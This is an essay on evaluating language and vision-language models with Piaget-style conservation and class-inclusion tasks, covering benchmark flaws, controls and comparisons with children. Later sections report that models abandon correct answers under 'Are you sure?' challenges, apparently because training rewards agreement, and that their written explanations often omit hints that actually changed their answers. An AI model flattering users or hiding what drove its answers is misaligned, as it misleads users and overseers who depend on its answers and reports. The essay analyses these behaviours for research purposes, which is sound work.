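### Newer models

Newer models have overtaken all those tested in ConservationBench, but nobody seems to have published their scores on it. They would probably do better. Luo and colleagues compared ConservationBench with nine other tests of vision, video and physical understanding and found that its scores correlated substantially with scores on all of them, and models have generally improved on such tests. It is not known how much of the bias towards "the same" remains.

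*FlowBench* tested newer models on photographs of real scenes, where GPT-6 Astra got 89.9% right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 88.9%, compared with 77.2% for people. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 points lower and Claude 5.0 points lower when they had to imagine the result of a move than when they saw a picture of it. These small differences are uncertain because the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra only half of the questions and Claude a fifth. On computer-generated scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% and people 64.2%. These results make it hard to argue that vision-language models in general can't work out the effects of a physical change, but they don't show that the models track amounts.

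Models still make simple visual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and found that 73% of their wrong answers came from visual perception questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. A model that can't reliably count mugs may also fail to notice when a coin is added in a conservation test.

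The exam overstates how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. It also barely tests reasoning about physical change, since only 4 of its 136 question families cover common sense and physical reasoning. It does not pair conserving problems with controls.

The five best models could answer at least one question in every family, but their rate of answering consistently ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. On a conservation test, a model like this might detect an added coin in one film and miss it in a nearly identical one. A single pair score would not distinguish this model from one that understood coins but never liquid, so researchers should report the results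 for each quantity and each repeated attempt.

Repeating a question doesn't always expose a visual error. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes tests in which recent models had to find objects in pictures and on screens. When a model missed an object, it usually missed it on every repeated attempt. When GPT-6.1 clicked on the wrong point, it repeated the error on a second attempt 83% of the time, while another model made the same error only 39% of the time. A conservation test could therefore check for missed coins by having a second model count the coins in the final frame whenever the first one answered "the same".

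## Class-inclusion questions put to models

Researchers have tested models on class inclusion much less than on conservation. BabyReasoningBench and CoreCognition both include Piaget-style class-inclusion questions, but the first has only 11 and the second mixes them with questions about something else. No published test seems to pair class-inclusion questions with controls, as ConservationBench does for conservation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, such as deciding whether a fact about all bears holds for a particular bear.

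Dhole based the 11 class-inclusion questions in BabyReasoningBench on Shipley's work on how such questions are worded ("more dogs or more animals?"). A tiny model trained on 10 million words got four right, and one trained on 100 million words got three. If the questions had three options each, guessing would get about as many right.

The scoring makes these results even harder to interpret. Dhole treated the option with the highest total probability as a continuation of the question as the model's answer. Such totals favour short options and common words, so a model might "choose" dogs over animals only because the word is shorter or more common. Dhole tried to keep the options about equally long, but did not enforce this strictly.

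### CoreCognition's questions about hierarchy

One of CoreCognition's 12 abilities is "hierarchical relation". *CogDevelop2K* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an early version of the test, defines it as class inclusion together with transitivity. Transitivity is the ability to work out that if stick A is longer than stick B, and B is longer than stick C, then A is longer than C. A single score for both abilities can't show how well a model did on either.

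One question in the appendix is whether a picture contains more dogs or more animals, which is Piaget's question with different nouns. Another, on the researchers' conference poster, is whether there are more windmills or more red buildings, and the correct answer is "the same". Neither of these classes includes the other, so a model can't succeed by naming the broader class and has to use the picture.

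The poster and the paper give different scores, shown here as percentages.

| | Poster | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.21 | 71.88 |
| o1 | – | 75.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.38 | 73.95 |
| GPT-4o | 59.62 | 57.52 |

According to the poster, people scored far higher than both models, but according to the paper, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly higher than people. Those small leads mean little because a score near 72% on about 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The human score of 71.88% is strangely low for educated adults on a task that most nine-year-olds pass.

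Ambiguous wording could be part of the reason. An adult who sees four dogs and two cats may take "animals" to mean the cats, as many children do. If people got 95% of clear questions and 50% of ambiguous ones right, about half the questions would have to be ambiguous to produce a score of 72%. That seems like a lot, given that fewer than one in ten of Winer and Falkner's adults made an error when nothing had misled them beforehand.

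Li and colleagues' method of collecting answers for the early version suggests other reasons. Their participants were 22 Chinese college students answering in English, and as few as two answered the questions on a given ability. If the later version used equally few people, one confused participant could have lowered the score considerably. The students could skip ambiguous questions, which should have reduced the effect of bad wording. The researchers accepted the questions only after two reviewers got at least 95% of them right, but reviewers may be better than newcomers at guessing what a question is meant to test.

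Matching people's scores on these questions does not show that a model understands inclusion. If people lost marks because they took "animals" to mean "the other animals", a model could outscore them by naming the broader class every time.

Larger models did modestly better on hierarchy, but not on most of the other early abilities. Conservation scores were largely unrelated to scores on the other abilities, although Piaget expected conservation and classification to develop together. That result is poor evidence about how the two concepts are related in models, because the conservation scores probably depended heavily on how readily each model answered "the same".

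### Classes with invented names

A model may have learned from its training text that asters are flowers, or it may recognise the whole question. Invented names remove both advantages. For example, if every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, then every dax is a blicket, but some blickets may not be daxes.

*Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested four models on several thousand reasoning problems about randomly chosen nonwords. Two of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Hierarchy was one of seven kinds of relation in the problems, and others included sameness, comparison and order in time. The researchers, at Ghent University, varied the number of premises, added irrelevant ones, and asked for a valid conclusion in some problems and an invalid one in others. The models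 generally did well, with some variation between relations, and shuffling the premises did not hurt their performance.

This is good evidence that models can reason about relations stated in the text without relying on familiar words. It is weaker evidence about class inclusion, because children who fail Piaget's task usually accept the equivalent fact that asters are flowers.

Understanding classes also involves knowing what one can conclude from "all". If all bears have a certain hormone, then a particular bear has it, but if some bears have it, that bear may not. The statement "bears have the hormone" falls in between, since it describes bears in general but allows exceptions. In 2002 the psychologist Susan Gelman (not the Gelman who devised the magic task) and colleagues found that children of four and over were most willing to extend a new property to a particular bear after hearing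 "all bears", less willing after "bears", and least willing after "some bears".

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with vision-language models. They first checked that the models had the basic abilities the task requires, as an experimenter checks that a child knows the word "flower". For each of 1,222 categories, they showed ten models five photographs and asked four questions about each photograph, one naming the right category and three naming wrong ones. The best model answered all 20 questions correctly for only 66% of the categories.

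A second check covered the words "all" and "some". For example, models were told that 20 blocks on a table were all red, then asked whether all the blocks were red. Many models often answered "no". They also answered "no", correctly, when asked whether all the blocks were blue. They seem to have answered "no" by default to questions containing "all", which the question about blue blocks alone would not have revealed. Only two models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, were nearly perfect on every kind of question.

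Padmanabhan and colleagues gave these two models the main experiment, using 100 categories that both recognised reliably and properties such as being "daxable". Like the children, both models were most likely to extend the property after "all", less likely after the bare plural and least likely after "some". The order was the same whether the question included a photograph of a bear or only mentioned "my bear".

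The researchers also compared the models' internal activity for different phrasings of the same idea. In the middle layers, "every bear" produced activity similar to "all bears", and "certain bears" similar to "some bears", so the models were grouping the statements by more than their exact words. The researchers did not alter this activity to test whether the answers depended on it.

These results give some reason to expect that adding "all" to the class-inclusion question would help models as it helps children. But "all" might make "yes" more likely whatever the question is about. To rule this out, a researcher could tell a model that all bears are daxable and then ask whether a wolf is daxable. A model that understands the statement should be no more confident that the wolf is daxable than if it had been told that some bears are.

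### Consistency from one level to the next

A model that recognises a photograph of a tiger shark should also identify it as a shark, a fish and an animal. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about the same picture at several levels of a taxonomy. One example asks about a moth at seven levels, from the animal kingdom through insects to its species. The wrong options include labels that a separate program rated as similar to the picture, to make them harder to rule out.

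A model can score well at each level and still be quite inconsistent across levels. If it were right 90% of the time at each of seven levels, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven levels right for only 48% of the pictures.

Inconsistent answers could mean that a model lacks information about how the classes are related, or that it has the information but doesn't use it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared language models with versions trained further on pictures and text. The extra training helped the models use their taxonomic knowledge but did not fundamentally change it. A wrong answer about asters and flowers may therefore reflect a failure of performance rather than of competence.

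### The conjunction fallacy

Adults make a mistake about probability with the same logical form as the children's error. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version, about 85% of them chose the second option.

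That can't be right, because feminist bank tellers are a subclass of bank tellers. If *B* means that Linda is a bank teller and *F* that she is a feminist, then:

*P*(*B* and *F*) = *P*(*B*) × *P*(*F* given *B*)

The last term is at most 1, so the combination can't be more likely than *B* alone. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists, the probability is 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". Someone who takes "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist will compare 4% with 1% instead. The same misreading leads a child to compare asters with tulips.

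The problem is easy to turn into a test for models, but the test is also easy to design badly. *zero shot classification test*, a data set on Hugging Face, asks whether Michael is more likely to be an accountant or an accountant who is careful. The single description is always correct, so a model could get full marks by picking the shorter option. A good control would join the descriptions with "or" instead of "and". Michael is at least as likely to be "an accountant or a teacher" as to be "an accountant", so the longer option would be the better answer.

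Researchers should also avoid scoring this problem by the total probability of each option's text, the method Dhole used for class inclusion. A sequence of words can't be less probable than the same sequence with more words added, so any language model would tend to favour "an accountant" over "an accountant and careful", regardless of what the words mean. Asking for the option's letter or number, as the Hugging Face items do, avoids this bias.

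In *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), Jiang, Xie and colleagues tested whether models solved problems like the Linda problem by reasoning or by recognising familiar details. They changed names and other wording that didn't affect the logic. They concluded that most models still struggled with the logic, and that success on the classic problems depended largely on surface patterns. Those models are now out of date, and current ones may well answer correctly even when Linda's name is changed. The method is still useful because the original Linda problem is so well known that a correct answer to it is almost no evidence of reasoning.

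### A better test

A better class-inclusion test would vary the numbers, the wording and the names separately. Suppose a model sees three pictures and must say whether each shows more asters, more flowers, or the same number of both. The table shows how four kinds of responder would answer.

| Picture | Understands inclusion | Compares the subclasses | Always names the superclass | Always says "the same" |
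|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 asters, 3 tulips | Flowers | Asters | Flowers | The same |
| 4 asters, 4 tulips | Flowers | The same | Flowers | The same |
| 5 asters, no tulips | The same | Asters | Flowers | The same |
| Number correct | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The picture without tulips is the most useful because it is the only one for which always naming the superclass gives a wrong answer. When there are equal numbers of asters and tulips, someone comparing the two will say "the same", which shows that their answer of "asters" to the first picture did not come from a habit of repeating the first name in the question.

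As with the pair score, researchers should give a model credit only if it gets the whole set right. A model that always names the superclass would then score 0% instead of 67%.

The researcher would then ask about each picture in three wordings: the standard question, one about "all the flowers", and one that names asters, tulips and flowers. For the picture without tulips, the third wording needs an option for a tie between asters and flowers. Before asking any of these, the researcher should have the model count the asters and the tulips, so that a failure of vision isn't mistaken for a failure to understand classes.

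A matching set of written problems would use invented names. For example, a model could be told that every dax and every fep is a wug, that nothing is both a dax and a fep, and that a box contains only five daxes and three feps. It would then be asked whether the box contains more daxes or more wugs. In half of the problems, "dax" should name the superclass and "wug" one of the subclasses, in case the model favours one of the words. The same problems with asters and tulips would show whether a change in the model's answers came from the invented names or from the switch to text.

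The answers could then point to different explanations:

- A model that gets every set right, in all the wordings and with both kinds of name, probably understands inclusion for small collections.
- If it compares the subclasses only when the wording is standard, it has probably taken "flowers" to mean the tulips. Its correct answers to the clearer questions should count in its favour, as they did for Politzer's children.
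- A model that compares the subclasses in every wording has a more serious problem, since the clearer questions leave little room for that misreading.
- Naming the superclass for all three pictures suggests a habit. If the model also answers "wugs" every time, it has probably learned a general rule that the broader class is larger. If it does this only with flowers, a memorised reply is more likely.

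Another version would leave out the numbers to test what Politzer calls the necessary judgement. If the text says that a vase contains some asters and at least one tulip, there must be more flowers than asters. If it says that the vase contains some asters and *possibly* some tulips, the correct answer is that we can't tell whether there are more flowers than asters or equally many. A model that has only learned that the whole is larger than its part would answer "more flowers" in both cases.

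## Where the comparison with children breaks down

With good controls, a researcher can find out which rule a model's answers follow. Comparisons with children usually aim for more than that. They treat the result as a sign of how far the model has developed, and the argument behind them is simple:

- Children who fail Piaget's task lack the concept, and children who pass have it.
- Models take the same task.
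- So a model that fails lacks the concept, and a model that passes has it.

Some comparisons also give the model an age or a stage, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4.

Children's results on these tasks are a shaky guide to whether they have the concept, since some children fail because they misread the question. Even if the results were a reliable guide, that would depend on how children without the concept behave, and a model without it may behave differently. Ivanova (2023), in *Running cognitive evaluations on large language models*, asks whether passing a human test for an ability shows that a model has it. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls*, review the assumptions researchers make when they match measures of a model's performance to measures of people's.

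The same pass can be stronger or weaker evidence of a concept, depending on the group tested. Let *h* be the share of test-takers with the concept who pass, and *f* the share of those without it who pass anyway. If we initially think a test-taker is equally likely to have or lack the concept, a pass changes the probability that they have it to *h*/(*h* + *f*).

Suppose a child and a model are each 50% likely to have the concept, and either would pass the task 90% of the time if they had it (*h*). Most children without the concept pick the longer row, so their chance of passing (*f*) might be 10%, and a pass raises the probability that a child has the concept to 90%. Many models answer "the same" by default, so *f* might be 90% for them, and a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

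### A film, a sentence and a glass of water

A child sees coloured water being poured from one glass into another and probably has experience of pouring and spilling drinks. ConservationBench gives a model between 3 and 16 frames, whereas video at 30 frames a second would record a ten-second pour in 300. A written problem describes the whole event in a sentence. The model's version is easier in one respect, because its input includes both the first and last frames when it answers, while the child has to remember how things looked at the start.

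Psychologists who compare infants with adults, or chimpanzees with people, have long had to deal with mismatches like these. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone comparing people with machines should take the same care. For example, babies may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about falling. They look longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

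Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons and draws three ways of making them from research on image recognition:

- Researchers can put human limits on the machine. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog, though people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still work on networks with a simulated human retina. The changes they found looked doglike, and they fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.
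- They can put the machine's limits on people. Some networks label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.
- They can fit the task to each. People recognise a cropped picture until the crop reaches a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually, but the researchers had used crops selected for people. With crops selected for networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

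Luo and colleagues showed people the same frames the models saw, and the people got nearly everything right. The small number of frames therefore can't be the only reason the models did worse. People may use their long experience of pouring to infer what happened between frames, but that knowledge is close to what the test is supposed to measure.

The human score needs checking as well. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Luo and colleagues left out a participant whose run of chance-level answers suggested inattention, so their near-perfect human score describes only adults who were paying attention. Excluding such participants is standard practice, but researchers usually count the same pattern in a model as a failure to understand.

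### Different tempting answers

Piaget's tasks are hard for children because a wrong answer is tempting. Language models are often biased toward a different answer, which can change with the format of the problem.

| Who answers | Tempting answer | A problem on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most five-year-olds | The longer row has more | Someone spreads out one of two equal rows |
| GPT-4o, given a single picture | The shorter, denser row has more | Two equal rows have different lengths |
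| Most models in ConservationBench, given a film | The same | Someone adds a coin while spreading a row |
| Models given captions of the liquid and playdough films | The amount changed | Someone pours all the liquid |

For most models shown a film, then, the non-conserving control serves the same purpose as the conserving problem does for a child. If we fit the task to each group, as Firestone suggests, we would compare children's scores on conserving problems with models' scores on non-conserving controls.

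The errors also differ in kind. A child who picks the longer row is responding to something in the scene, but a model that answers "the same" after someone has added a coin may not be responding to the scene at all. In that respect, the model's error is closer to that of an adult who knows that moving coins doesn't change their number and so doesn't look closely.

### Abilities in a different order

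Piaget's stages are informative only if children acquire abilities in a fairly fixed order. To check this, a researcher can sort children by whether they pass only an earlier task, only a later one, both or neither. If the earlier ability is necessary for the later one, almost no child should pass only the later task.

Models often have abilities that children develop late but lack ones that children develop early, a pattern that is supposed to be rare. On the CoreCognition benchmark, GPT-4o got 97% of questions about tools right but only 53% of those about hidden objects, which babies keep track of. Across the models Li and colleagues tested, several of the later abilities correlated strongly with one another, but three abilities from infancy, including knowing that hidden objects still exist, correlated only weakly with most of the later ones. Larger models were slightly worse than smaller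 ones at working out what a scene looks like from another viewpoint, whereas children get better at this as they grow.

Nor do the models share a different order of their own. The table gives four of CoreCognition's scores, as percentages.

| Ability | People | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B-Instruct | QVQ-72B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another viewpoint | 91.99 | 43.06 | 70.79 | 83.25 |
| Conservation | 88.89 | 69.97 | 73.64 | 81.01 |
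| Understanding intentions | 81.98 | 85.20 | 34.03 | 30.68 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.72 | 77.51 | 54.99 | 49.59 |

GPT-4o did better on the two abilities that Li and colleagues assign to the last stage, while the other two models did better on the earlier ones. The reversal is suspiciously large, and seven of the models in the published table show it for viewpoints and intentions, so a difference in how the researchers ran or scored them might have caused it. If the scores are right, though, no single sequence fits even these few models.

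Calling a model "preoperational" therefore explains nothing, because the label only restates the result of the test that the model failed. When applied to a child, the label supports predictions about other tasks, though weaker ones than Piaget hoped for. Different tests can also suggest very different ages for models. GPT-4 scored at the level of a 20-year-old on CogLM's written questions, while GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, correctly answered only 22% of ConserveBench's single-picture questions about number.

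### Do missing early abilities make models brittle?

Li and colleagues interpret the mismatch differently. They think models lack the core knowledge on which people's later abilities rest, so a small change to a problem can make the models fail. This would also explain Moravec's paradox, the old observation that tasks people find effortless are hard for machines.

The argument that early abilities support later reasoning in models relies on comparing their CoreCognition scores with their scores on 26 public tests and nine broader abilities. Except for perspective-taking and intuitive physics, the abilities in CoreCognition predicted most of the other scores. But models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, whatever the reason. The result also fits poorly with the weak correlations between abilities within CoreCognition. If tracking hidden objects supported later reasoning,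 it should predict the later abilities on the same test.

One objection is that a machine might reach general intelligence without first acquiring the abilities of human infants. Li and colleagues reply that other animals share some of these abilities, so they may reflect principles that any intelligent system has to learn. This is possible, but infants and other animals also share an evolutionary history and the need to find food and avoid falls, which language models lack.

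Their practical proposal, to teach models the early abilities before the main training, could settle more of the argument. If models trained this way handled altered problems better than otherwise identical models without the early training, including problems unrelated to objects and quantities, the explanation would gain real support. Improvement on conservation tasks alone would show only that the models had learned conservation.

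### Asking "Are you sure?"

Children sometimes change a correct answer when an adult repeats the question, and models can react similarly to a challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that models treat the challenge as a sign of error, which is much the same explanation psychologists give for children.

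When a question is repeated, models probably change their answers for a different reason than children do. Children learn from experience what adults mean by repeating a question. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also mentions research that altered models' internal activity and traced the behaviour to a late step that overrode a correct internal state, so in those cases the model had the information it needed to answer correctly.

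The procedures differ too. Piaget's experimenter repeats the question after visibly changing something, whereas a model is asked "Are you sure?" when nothing has changed. This is closer to the task in which Baucal and colleagues poured juice into an identical glass. Models get each question only once in ConservationBench, so repetition can't explain their errors there.

The wording of a challenge affects how often models change their answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The more aggressive challenges produced more agreement. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds a control in which the model is asked to state its final answer again without being challenged. Without such a control, a researcher might blame the challenge for changes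 that would have happened anyway.

*Not One Belief* (2026) separates disagreeing with a model from suggesting another answer. For short factual questions, almost all of the effect came from the suggested answer. Piaget's challenges combined the two, since the examiner might report that another child thought the tall glass held more. A version of the task for models should sometimes report only that another child disagreed.

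Recent findings conflict on whether challenging a model's answer can also improve it. In *Not One Belief*, challenges that gave no new information turned correct answers into wrong ones but did not lead models to correct their mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if the model is allowed to reason before answering. The length of the reply may explain the disagreement, so a conservation test should keep reply length fixed or vary it deliberately.

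A model that changes its answers at random could appear to get better at conservation. Suppose a model answers "the same" on 90% of conserving films and 60% of controls. The correct answer for controls is "changed", so it gets 40% of them right. When challenged, it switches 46% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. It now answers "the same" on 53.2% of conserving films and 50.8% of controls. Its score on the controls has risen to 49.2%, but the difference between its rates of "the same" answers on the two kinds of film has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 2.4.

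Reversing a share *r* of the answers at random multiplies that difference by 1 − 2*r*, but a model that mostly reversed its wrong answers would increase it. Researchers should therefore challenge right and wrong answers equally hard and report the results for each.

Piaget expected a child who understood conservation to keep the same answer when challenged. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) put leading models under much heavier pressure by arguing at length against claims they had firmly endorsed. Every model eventually conceded or at least suspended judgement, even after describing the opposing claim in terms such as "cannot be true".

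By Piaget's standard, changing an answer when challenged counts against the models, but holding firm isn't always a sign of understanding. The paper notes that people often protect their most basic beliefs by refusing to consider arguments against them. Someone who calls the examiner's suggestion silly may understand conservation no better than someone who tries to answer it. *Who Flips?* (2026) distinguishes social pressure from counterarguments, and a conservation test should too. A model that changes its answer after "I don't believe you" has a different weakness from one that accepts a clever but false argument about evaporation.

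### Can a model's reasons be trusted?

Piaget also relied on children's explanations, such as the identity argument that the amount of water is the same because nobody added any. A six-year-old who says this probably hasn't read it in a psychology book, but a language model was probably trained on texts that contain it, so the model can produce the argument whether or not anything like it led to the answer.

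Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always first. The models' answers to new questions shifted towards the first option, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

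Models that write out long reasoning before answering have the same problem to some degree. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but these results show that fluent reasoning can leave out what changed the model's answer.

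*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model's activity estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. A model could likewise give Piaget's three arguments for a conservation answer it had reached in some other way.

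Children, like language models, may be justifying answers they have already chosen. But a child usually comes up with reasons by trying to make sense of the scene, while a model can draw on many explanations that people have already written.

A model's reasons can still be useful clues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong answer, but its remark that both glasses contained orange liquid showed that it had detected the liquid left behind. A researcher could test whether a stated reason affects the answer by editing the reason. If changing "none was left behind" to "some was left behind" in the model's written reasoning doesn't change its final answer, the sentence probably had little effect on that answer.

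### Models as cultural technologies

If a model gets both its answers and its reasons from texts, a child may be the wrong comparison. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are better understood as a way for people to use information that others have gathered. They compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Gopnik is a developmental psychologist, so the distinction from children deserves some weight.

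In this account, children perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise them as evidence comes in, whereas large AI models summarise and reorganise what people have already produced. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. By the same reasoning, its answer to a conservation question about two glasses of water draws on the work of generations of psychology teachers. Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, describes models as more like "a new form of information retrieval" than like minds. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 follow-up, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making.

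The account explains why a model could give the textbook answer about conservation without ever having played with water. It also leads Farrell and colleagues to expect that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Models often did badly on old puzzles with small alterations, which fits this prediction well.

Other results fit less well with the description of models as cultural technologies. Models can track invented objects through a story, and the best ones have beaten people at predicting the result of a described movement in photographs of real scenes. A library catalogue is also a cultural technology, but it can't do either of these things. The description may be right about where models' abilities come from and how people use them, but it doesn't settle what a trained network can compute. Shultz's small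 network also learned entirely from examples, yet it came close to a concept of number.

### When the test hides an ability

A model may also fail because the test requires abilities other than understanding the concept. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They used 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

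For two kinds of reasoning problem, the study compared having a model write out an answer with having it choose between given answers. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. For grammar and word prediction, the study compared asking a model about a sentence with directly measuring the probabilities it assigned to words.

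For answers scored right or wrong, they measured the "demand gap" in log odds. If *p* is the accuracy with the easier method and *q* the accuracy with the more demanding one, the gap is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]. A small model that scored 60% and 20% would have a gap of 1.79, while a large one that scored 95% and 85% would have a gap of 1.21.

The gap was significantly smaller for larger models in analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not in problems like the one about the coat. In one model, the less demanding methods also revealed abilities earlier in training. Hu and Frank deny that a small model represents a young child and a large one an adult. They use size only as a rough measure of the resources a model has for handling a test.

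This suggests another explanation for why larger models did better on ConservationBench's controls. Larger models may be no better at understanding quantity, but better at processing several images and a long question. A low-demand test could compare the probability a model assigns to "the same" on each film and its control. If the probability were 95% for the conserving film and 75% for the control, the model would usually answer "the same" to both, but a consistent difference across many pairs would show that it detects something about the change. Companies often don't release these probabilities, and Hu and Frank had to leave out models without them.

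### How much charity is too much?

People can blame task demands for any failure. If a model misses an added coin, they can blame the photograph, the number of frames, the wording, or the training that made the model agreeable. If such explanations are always accepted, no failure could show that a model lacks the concept. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by attributing every success to an unidentified shortcut.

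Some of the failures Firestone describes persisted under fair testing. A chimpanzee called Nim could not speak English, possibly because of the shape of a chimpanzee's vocal tract, so researchers taught Nim sign language. Nim still did not learn its grammar. Nine image-recognition networks similarly failed to learn whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were clear, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep, but only for networks of that design, and accepts that a better test might still show otherwise.

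An excuse for a failure should therefore come with a prediction. If Gemini 2.5 Pro misses leftover liquid because the image is too small, it should succeed with a close-up. If it then describes the leftover liquid correctly but still answers "the same", poor vision no longer explains the error. The easier test must also keep its controls, or the model may succeed only because its default answer happens to be correct. After several reasonable excuses have failed, the simplest conclusion is that the model lacks the concept, at least for that range of problems.

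Giving a model the benefit of the doubt when it fails a task also matters less for some purposes. Someone who wants a robot to notice that half the medicine is still in the bottle needs it to do so correctly, whatever hidden competence it has.

### Keeping the contrasts without the stages

Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, suggests using developmental methods to find out what abstractions underlie models' behaviour, which doesn't require treating the model as a child. In an online thread from the same year, Frank lists what a claim about a model's abilities needs, including dozens of new test items, repeated answers, varied prompts, a control condition and an argument that the test measures the ability in question. ConservationBench does well on most of these points. The last is the hardest to satisfy, because fifty years of evidence about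 what the task measures in children doesn't automatically apply to models.

The methods carry over better. Psychologists changed one feature of the task at a time to find out why children failed, and researchers can do the same with models.

| Contrast used with children | Version for a model | If the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| An adult or a teddy bear moves the counters | A hand or a rolling ball moves the coins | The apparent cause of the change matters |
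| The child sees the pouring or only the final glasses | The model gets all the frames or only the last | The earlier frames affect the answer |
| The adult asks once or twice | The model answers once, or again without a challenge | Repetition alone affects the answer |
| The quantity stays the same or changes | The model gets a film and its matched control | Something that differs between the films affects the answer |

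*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared children, adults and models on the same kind of analogy, first in familiar letters and then in less familiar symbols. Children and adults could transfer the method to the new symbols, but the models of that time could not. This comparison is informative because it measures each group against its own performance on the familiar version. A similar study of conservation could test whether children and models that succeed with coins also succeed with shells and then with water, with controls for each.
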